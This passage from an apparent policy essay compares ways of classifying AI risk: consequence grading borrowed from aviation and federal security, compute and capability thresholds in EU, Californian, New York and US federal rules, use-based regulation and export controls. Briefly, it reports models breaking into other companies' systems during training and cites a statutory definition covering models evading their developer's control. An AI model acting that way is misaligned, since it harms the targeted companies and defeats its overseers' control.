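Taking human control into account is reasonable when the driver is already steering, but it is riskier when the machine does most of the driving and the human is supposed to step in, as the Florida crash shows. A regulator who applied the same idea to AI would need evidence of how closely people actually supervise a system, because an instruction in the manual proves little.

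Carmakers needed two standards to cover failure in the broad sense. ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions. The National Academies describe a companion standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

### Federal computer systems and the highest impact

US federal agencies grade their computer systems by the damage a security breach could do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out the rules in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. The rules distinguish three kinds of loss: someone sees information they shouldn't (confidentiality), someone alters or destroys it (integrity), or people who need it can't get to it (availability).

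For each kind of information on a system, the agency rates the impact of each kind of loss as low, moderate or high. High impact means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death or an organisation being unable to carry out one of its main functions. The system's rating for each kind of loss is the highest rating given to any kind of information on it, a rule known as the *high-water mark*.

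NIST gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and routine administrative records. Losing the integrity or availability of the sensor data would have a high impact, while every rating for the administrative records is low. The system as a whole therefore rates high for integrity and availability. Its confidentiality rating starts at low, but the plant's managers raise it to moderate because a breach could also reveal how the system works. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the overall level, so the system is high-impact.

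The high-water mark prevents an agency from averaging away a serious danger, but it can require more protection than some programs need. For instance, a program that tracks hospital staff's working hours will get the protection that patients' treatment records need if it shares a system with them. An agency can reduce this burden by keeping the two on separate systems.

FIPS 199 also covers deliberate attacks, whereas the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events engineers consider in this analysis. That difference matters for AI because much of the harm that worries regulators would come from people deliberately misusing a working system.

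### Applying the approach to AI

The US government has used a consequence test for its own AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, told federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to identify *high-impact AI*. A use of AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. These included effects on civil liberties, access to housing or credit, health and critical infrastructure. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, provide human oversight and stop using any that did not comply.

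The budget office also listed uses that it presumed to be high-impact, such as controlling the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. An agency could rebut the presumption in writing if a particular use didn't meet the definition. This resembles Annex III and its exemption, except that the agency using the AI did the classifying, based on the part the output played in its own decisions. The same chatbot could be high-impact in an office that decides benefit claims but not in a press office, regardless of how the vendor described it.

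Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, wrote for companies that build or deploy AI. They intended their advice to supplement NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Their scale runs from very low to very high impact and closely follows one that NIST uses for information security, with wording much like that of FIPS 199. To this they added factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic:

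- failures that could strike several critical services at once because they have a weakness in common
- harms that build up across a population, such as the same bias affecting large numbers of people
- many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the original purpose
- goal misspecification, for example through a short-term measure of success

The third factor differs most from a purpose test. Barrett and colleagues advise that a system's overall risk assessment can change if people might well use it for something more sensitive than its maker planned, even when the planned use seems harmless. They also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they can't yet measure its probability or size, especially if it could be catastrophic. They set no numerical threshold for catastrophe, unlike some later laws on the most capable models.

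This advice pushes companies to look further, but it leaves them a lot of discretion. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a model has "many" high-impact misuses. The guidance also allows a quick first screening, so that companies don't spend money on detailed studies of systems that look low-risk. If the screening wrongly rates a system as low-risk, nobody might ever do the detailed study.

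Bloomfield and Rushby add that assessors should grade the decision they are about to make as well as the system. They ask how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could then recover from it. Suppose a program ranks emergency patients. A hospital could try it on one ward for a month, with a nurse checking each ranking, or a health ministry could install it in every hospital in the country. The program and its worst single error are the same in both cases, but a mistaken decision to start the trial would be noticed sooner and be easier to reverse. The ministry should therefore demand much stronger evidence than the hospital.

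A consequence test is less blunt when it is applied to each decision to deploy a system, because a potentially dangerous system can start in a small, reversible trial without first meeting the standard for national use. However, regulators must reassess the system each time the scale changes, and they must judge correctly what is reversible, since even a short trial could leak patient records, which can't be undone.

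### The objection that consequences presuppose a purpose

Critics of consequence-based classification argue that it still depends on designer intent, which it is supposed to replace. Engineers can't say how bad a failure would be until they know what the system does and where it will operate, and they normally learn both from the designer.

Safety engineers' own definitions support this objection. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". Its outline of a safety assessment begins with identifying the functions the system is to perform, which engineers must know before they can classify what could go wrong.

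The severity of a failure also depends on the setting. Losing an instrument may matter much more in cloud than in clear weather. The National Academies note that the same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in commercial service than in military service. The exposure and controllability scores for cars assume particular roads and drivers. Barrett and colleagues want companies to look beyond intended uses, but even they assume that a company has identified at least one before it starts.

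If the designer leaves out a function or a setting, the class may be too low even if everyone does the remaining work carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to an earlier stage, when engineers are supposed to ensure that the requirements cover every hazard. Their example is MCAS, the automatic flight-control function involved in two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The safety work on MCAS had not addressed the hazards of a fault in a single sensor.

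Dobbe's account of a Dutch scandal shows that how severe a failure appears depends on how far the analysis follows its consequences. Dutch authorities used a risk classification system in checking childcare benefits, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An analyst who describes the system's function as choosing files for review would conclude that the worst failure is an unnecessary review. Dobbe argues that the analysis should have followed a wrong classification through to its effects on the family's finances and health. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles.

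The objection is correct that a consequence test needs a function, but inspectors don't have to take the maker's word for what that function is. They can observe what a product does and whom it affects, and can add functions that the maker left out. Aircraft makers propose their own severity classes, but the FAA expects them to coordinate with it early and has to approve the result. This works well enough for a product with a settled job, such as an autopilot. It works much less well for a model that customers will build into products its developer has never heard of. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the developer of such a model can hardly carry out the early steps of a safety analysis, and that the companies that build the applications must do them.

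### Grading by connections

One reply to the objection is to classify a system by what it is connected to and what it can change. A regulator would ask which records the system can alter, which machines it can operate and whether it can spend money. An inspector can check these facts about an installation without knowing what anyone intended.

Engineers in some fields already classify systems by the consequences of failure. FIPS 199 grades a computer system by the information it holds. The FAA has manufacturers examine equipment such as pressurised bottles for dangers like explosion and toxic gas, which can hurt people even if the aircraft's functions are unaffected. This approach also rewards good design. A company that gives its assistant read-only access to patient records removes one way for it to do harm and could get a lower risk class.

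Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a related measure called a *guard*, a separate and simpler component that checks what the main system is about to do. A guard on a program that sets drug doses could block any dose above a safe maximum, so the AI's worst error would do less harm. A guard works when checking an answer is easier than producing it. The one on drug doses would catch a dose ten times too high, but probably not one within the normal range but wrong for the patient.

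The main weakness of grading by connections is that it misses harm caused by people acting on what a system tells them. WHOOP's wristband operated no medical equipment, yet a false reading could lead the wearer to put off treatment. Likewise, a nurse can act on bad advice from a chatbot that has no access to the hospital's computers. Regulators could count everything that a reader might do with a text as a connection, but then almost every chatbot would be connected to almost everything. Counting only direct control would leave out much of the misuse that a consequence test should catch.

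A system's connections can also change after it is sold. A customer can link a drafting assistant to the customer's own payment system in an afternoon, so the developer's classification may soon be out of date. The customer would then have to take responsibility for classifying the system, because it knows what the system can access, but it may have no safety engineers.

### Assuming the worst credible function

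The other reply is to assume the most dangerous realistic use and classify the system by that. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this with the nuclear industry's *design basis events*, which are justified worst cases that a plant must withstand. Engineers who plan for the largest credible tsunami, for example, don't need to predict which one will come. Makers of generic car parts take a milder approach, designing for an assumed use before any carmaker has placed an order.

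If AI systems were classified by the consequences of failure, a maker could not lower a powerful product's risk class by describing it as a toy. The classification would also cover misuse, since the worst credible use of a model that can find software flaws is probably an attack.

But the classification depends mostly on which consequences count as credible. Records of past earthquakes help engineers estimate the largest tsunami, but nobody has a comparable record for new AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrate on catastrophic misuse without explaining how those cases were chosen. They note that other researchers have looked at health care, law and education and found very different hazards, such as unfairness. They also doubt that studying the worst case is enough, because a minor harm can become intolerable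 when an everyday system repeats it on a vast scale. They would have assessors study representative uses as well.

A worst-case test can also fail to distinguish between systems. Almost any capable language model could advise a patient or help a fraudster. If the regulator assumes such uses for all of them, they all fall into the strict class, including the one that a small firm uses to summarise meeting minutes. That firm would gain nothing by limiting its product to minutes. The regulator could separate the models by how much each would help the fraudster, but then it would be measuring capability.

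The FAA faced a smaller version of this problem with some emergency equipment, including emergency lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios for analysing failures of this equipment, so it exempted the equipment from the usual probability analysis and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards in every general-purpose model without first deciding what each model's worst use would be. The regulator would still have to know which safeguards work, and developers of fairly harmless models would have to pay for them too.

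## Capability thresholds as a substitute for consequences

Nobody can predict everything that customers will build with a general-purpose model, so it is hard to grade the model by the consequences of failure. Rules for the most capable models, often called *frontier* models, therefore use capability thresholds as a stand-in.

According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a study of British AI policy, the idea took hold in 2023. The most capable models needed vast computing power, and the amount was growing about fourfold each year. Supporters argued that a government could therefore limit its rules to a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics worried that this would centralise power and focus attention on speculative threats to national security.

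### From training compute to actual harm

A threshold based on training compute tracks consequences only if compute predicts capability, capability predicts the harm that someone could do, and possible harm predicts the harm that actually happens.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

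$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in about a month.

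Compute is only loosely linked to capability, and the link is weakening. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Models for different media, such as text and images, use very different amounts of compute. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation. Developers increasingly spend compute when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. They also train models on the output of other models, which makes it unclear which model's operations to count.

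A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations after about three years and four months. Raising the threshold would correct the first problem but make the second worse.

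How well a capability score indicates possible harm depends on what the test measures. A high score on biology questions shows that a model can answer such questions, but a person who wants to cause harm may also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which the test doesn't cover. A score can also understate what a model can do, because users sometimes get better results with prompts or tools that the testers didn't try.

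Whether a model's potential harm becomes actual depends on how people distribute and use it. A company can monitor and withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A mediocre model that thousands of employers use to screen applicants may also do more damage than a highly capable one that few people can access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that harm can arise even if a company never releases a model, and that risk comes from the company's hardware and governance as well as its software. For example, a badly guarded model could be stolen, a risk that its test scores don't measure.

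### Four kinds of threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models costing more than $100 million to train. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that exceeds a set value receives extra scrutiny. They distinguish four kinds of threshold by the quantity measured.

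| Kind | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the value is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from keeping injury records | Before training | Small firms can build risky models |
| Cost | Training compute | US clean-air rules require permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate | Says little about how people will use the model |
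| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Stricter EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users | After release | Developers may not know, especially with open models |

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to prevent misuse should look at test results, and one that worries about disruption across society should look at impact. If the aim is to protect start-ups, company size may be a suitable criterion.

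Practical constraints often favour measures less closely tied to consequences. Impact comes closest to the consequences that regulators care about, but they can measure it only once the model is in use, which is too late for rules about how to train it. A threshold also works poorly if outsiders can't check it. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier New York law on AI that left companies to decide whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Training compute became the most common measure because developers can estimate it early and data centre operators may be able to verify it. These are good administrative reasons, but they don't make compute a good measure of danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators who use compute at all should treat it as a simple first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

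### The EU's systemic-risk tier

The AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models comes close to that advice. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the "systemic risk" tier if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can accept or reject this. The Commission can also place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the systemic-risk tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that decision, which include the model's size, training data,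 test results and reach. For instance, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

The provider of a model in the tier has four main duties, whatever the model's intended purpose. The provider must test the model (including by trying to provoke bad behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

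The Act's definition of systemic risk does mention consequences, namely effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights that can spread at scale. But the Commission doesn't have to show that a particular model is likely to have such effects before the duties apply. Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when negotiators proposed the figure. The Commission can amend the number, and will have to keep raising it if the tier is to stay small.

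### Catastrophic harm in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bases developers' duties on training compute and revenue. A *frontier model* is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Its developer must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents. A developer whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*.

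The law defines catastrophic risk by severity. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
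- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's law contains a consequence test, but only developers that cross the compute and revenue thresholds have to write a framework around it. A small company with a 10²⁶ model needs no framework, however dangerous the model is. The test also leaves out many harms that other consequence tests would count. An aviation regulator would treat an accident that killed 40 people as catastrophic, but the accident would not meet California's test. A biased model that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of families would not meet it either, because the law counts only deaths, injuries and property damage from a single incident.

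The revenue test is hard to reconcile with the report Newsom commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues advised against general measures of company size, because companies such as DeepSeek had shown that a small developer can build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A revenue test does protect start-ups from paperwork. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, as the report urged.

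New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a higher threshold for harm of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law, including the revenue test. Legislators in both states based their casualty figures on what they were willing to call a catastrophe, not on accident data, which the British aviation authority used for Concorde.

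### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

SB 53 lets companies set, in their own frameworks, the capability levels that should trigger safeguards. Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will apply certain protections before it releases the model or trains it further. For example, one trigger in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

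*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

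These scores measure only what companies promise, and a company may do more in practice. The benchmark is also demanding for a young field. But companies could promise more, since a framework that combined the strongest existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%. Vague wording such as "we may consider pausing" commits a company to very little that it could violate, which matters more now that the law refers to these documents. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can be fined up to $1 million under SB 53 for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

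Companies have kept revising the frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Its policy still has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its September 2026 system card, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

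Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and either an observed or an expected speed-up is enough to meet it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A threshold that allows forecasts gives earlier warning than a test score can, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and the company can delay its duties by forecasting slower progress.

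### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government adopted its own capability threshold after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

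The order tests capability directly and does not mention training compute. But it covers only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not qualify.

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

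The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the points still unclear. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn from the questions. Hiding the rules on which models must be tested is harder to justify, because an American developer without government contacts can't look up whether its model is covered.

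Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by US companies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed further details from US media in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Developers would submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, and companies and officials might disagree about what that phrase means. The government could also review open-weight models later if their capabilities jumped.

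If these reports are right, the exemption is hard to justify under either a capability test or a consequence test. Open models don't yet match the best closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, so they would fall below the threshold anyway and need no exemption. An open model that did reach the threshold would be the most important kind to check before release, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since it spares American open-model developers a delay while they compete with Chinese ones.

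The phrase "state-of-the-art" raises a separate problem, which the AI Act shares, because a relative threshold covers only the models that are currently most capable. A model that can break into hospital networks today can probably still do so in two years, but by then better models will exist, and a new model with the same ability may escape review. Letting it skip review would be reasonable if defenders had used the time to fix the weaknesses that such models exploit. The order tries to arrange this through early access for trusted partners and a clearinghouse that coordinates software repairs. But a rural hospital that installs updates late would still be vulnerable to an attacker whose model is no longer the best.

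Some observers doubt that the scheme is voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the government had already used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and wrote that the government had asked it to. The wider release followed only after the administration approved it, according to a news report on 8 July. The think tank opposes the administration, but OpenAI's own statement is good evidence that the request affected the launch. The capability threshold may matter less than the text suggests, because officials were already holding back a model before the framework existed.

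Congress has yet to replace the order with a statute. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, June 2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act may therefore not last. A duty of care would bring American law closer to a consequence test, because courts normally ask what harm a company should have foreseen and what it did to prevent it.

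### Testing the proxy in a laboratory

If a model's biology scores predict danger, access to the model should help an untrained person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The study randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks modelled a laboratory procedure for producing viruses.

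Help from the models made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

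The result is good evidence against the assumption that high scores translate directly into practical ability. Models at the time did well on written biology tests, yet most novices who used them could not finish the work. The result also suggests that some company thresholds were cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Caution is defensible because a company that waits for proof of danger may act too late, but on this evidence novices posed less danger than the test scores implied.

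The trial can't rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished in either group that it could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, but it would probably miss a doubling.

The result also doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer and much more capable. It covers novices, whereas a trained biologist might need help with only one difficult step and might recognise when the model was wrong. It also covers work that people do with their hands. In hacking, the model can carry out the task itself, so what it can do in a test is much closer to what it can do to a victim. A regulator could reasonably trust a cyber benchmark more than a biology quiz, and should repeat trials like this one as models improve.

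### Regulating uses instead of models

Critics of frontier rules argue that governments should regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) summarise the case that this leaves developers free to experiment without licences and many technical standards. Britain adopted this approach in 2022, when its government asked existing regulators to oversee AI at the point of use. By February 2024 ministers accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules, and the Labour party promised such rules before winning that year's election. Ritchie and colleagues report that Labour had not introduced them by mid-2025.

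In the best-known version of this argument, the 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, for what and with which protections. For example, the text of a scam email that asks the reader to click on a link may be identical to that of an honest marketing email. The harmful part is the website behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer can't train the model to refuse the scam without making it refuse the marketing email too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email filters and web browsers.

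Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the email, and their argument rules out using a test score to certify that a model is safe. But a threshold is used only to decide which models deserve further attention, and they too see a use for model testing as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to respond to a high score, especially whether the developer should have to limit the model or society should strengthen its defences. Executive Order 14409 does some of both. Besides the benchmark, it directs agencies to strengthen their computer systems and prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into others' systems.

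Rules about use also depend on a user who will obey them. A hospital will follow a rule about ranking patients, but a criminal who attacks the hospital is already breaking the law. Some harm occurs before anyone uses a product. Xinhua notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training. A rule that applied only to customers would not have covered those incidents.

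Ritchie and colleagues reply to the critics that many industries face regulation at several stages of a product's life. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors must prescribe it properly, and patients may not sell it on. An aircraft manufacturer, an airline and a pilot all have duties for the same aeroplane. Developers can also do things that their customers can't, such as change the training data or teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. And if thousands of products depend on a few models, one flaw could affect them all, much as the failure of a large bank can spread through an economy.

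The comparison with medicines and aircraft shows that governments needn't choose between regulating models and regulating uses. It gives weaker support for judging a model before anyone knows its use, because a drug company tests a medicine against a particular disease and an aircraft manufacturer knows its planes will carry people. Ritchie and colleagues take the economic objection more seriously than the slogan about regulating uses. They answer that most of the economic benefit will probably come from adopting AI widely rather than from developing it, so well-designed duties for a few developers need not slow growth much.

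Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third target, the large companies that develop frontier AI. Rules for a company can cover its security and its internal use of models, which a test of any single model would miss. But these rules would not cover a small company with a dangerous model, unless "large" were defined by something more closely tied to AI development than revenue or staff numbers.

Some duties make sense at the model stage even without a stated purpose. A developer can protect its model from theft, test it for hacking ability and tell customers about known weaknesses. Tests that depend on a particular use, such as ranking a hospital's emergency patients, still fall to whoever builds or deploys the finished system.

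## Export control of goods with civil and military uses

Goods with both civil and military uses are called *dual-use*. For example, a pump that moves corrosive liquid around a fertiliser plant could do the same job in a chemical weapons plant. Companies need a licence to export many dual-use goods.

Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what the maker designed the item for, what the item can do, or what the recipient will do with it (the *end use*). In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies separate rules for each of these under the Export Administration Regulations.

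### Parts "specially designed" for a controlled product

Many entries on the US control list cover a product and any parts "specially designed" for it. Since 2013 the regulations have defined that phrase in two steps, which exporters call catch and release.

The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance the list controls. It also catches any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a listed product, which is broad enough to include ordinary screws. The second step releases a part, an accessory or software if it meets any one of six conditions:

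- An official ruling has already placed it outside the "specially designed" controls.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer, spring or wire.
- It matches a part already in production for an uncontrolled or lightly controlled product.
- Its developer knew that it would go into both controlled products and uncontrolled or lightly controlled ones.
- Its developer had no particular product or type of product in mind.
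- Its developer meant it only for uncontrolled or lightly controlled products.

Suppose a company makes a bearing that fits a listed missile guidance unit. If its engineers developed the bearing for that unit alone, the company needs a licence to export it. If they planned from the start to sell it for factory robots as well, the bearing may be exported without one. But the company has to prove that plan with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans or contracts.

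The US rule is therefore harder to satisfy with a label than the AI Act's definition of intended purpose. An AI provider can rewrite its brochure before a product goes on sale, but a new brochure doesn't change what the bearing's engineers wrote years earlier. The rule would not help much with general-purpose AI models, because their developers have no particular product in mind, and for a machine part that would be a reason to release it from control.

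### Lists of measured performance

Other entries on the control list set numerical limits. The limits for advanced computer chips, which Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out, use a score called *total processing performance* (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bit length of each operation}$$

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, enough to put it in the main controlled class. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also in that class if its *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density limit, a buyer could avoid the control by linking many small, efficient chips. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 has a density of 6.7 if it measures 300 square millimetres, so it is in the main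 class. At 500 square millimetres the density is 4, which puts the chip in a second controlled class. At 700 square millimetres the density is 2.9, and the chip is in neither class.

An engineer can check these numbers without asking what the chip is for, but its purpose still matters a little. Below 4,800, the limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so many gaming chips are exempt. At 4,800 or above, the limits apply even to chips marketed for gaming.

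When limits are precise, makers also know exactly what to avoid. The 2022 chip rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly but computed just as fast. In 2023 BIS dropped that limit and added the one on density.

### Catch-all controls on the recipient

No list can include every item that might help a weapons programme, so governments also have *catch-all controls*, which apply to unlisted goods based on who will receive them or how the recipient will use them.

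Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 covers three end uses: work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or on missiles that could deliver them; military end uses in a country under an arms embargo; and use as parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU. An exporter needs authorisation if its national authority informs it that an item is or may be intended for one of these uses. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

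US catch-all controls work similarly, and BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need special scrutiny. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two cases that show how much depends on the buyer. Bosch, the German engineering company, paid a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and automotive software that its subsidiaries had made in Germany with American equipment. Bosch knew that the products would be used by the Chinese firm Huawei or its affiliates, and it needed a US licence to supply them. Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million after selling to a Chinese customer that it had reason to know was an alias of a military university on the Entity List.

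The Cadence case also shows a weakness of this approach, since a buyer can change its name or use a front company. In September 2025 BIS tried to close one gap by extending its controls to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. Within two months, during trade talks with China, it suspended the rule until November 2026.

### The holder's purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes furthest in making a prohibition depend on purpose. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. Chlorine for treating drinking water is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if its holder means to poison people with it.

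The convention also has schedules of chemicals, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check, but they don't limit the prohibition. A newly invented poison is illegal from the day someone makes it for use as a weapon, even if no official has heard of it, so the prohibition doesn't become outdated the way a fixed list does.

Purpose here means the current holder's purpose, even if the manufacturer had a different one. The holder can't simply assert a peaceful purpose, because Article II also requires the "types and quantities" to be consistent with it. A laboratory could believably keep a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

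This quantity check is hard to apply to AI. One copy of a model that a hospital uses to find weaknesses in its own network could also find them in thousands of others. Inspectors would have to look at what the user does with the model, because possessing it reveals little about its intended use.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a rule, usually called the diffusion rule, that added AI models to the control list for the first time. The new entry covered a model's *weights*, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy of the model.

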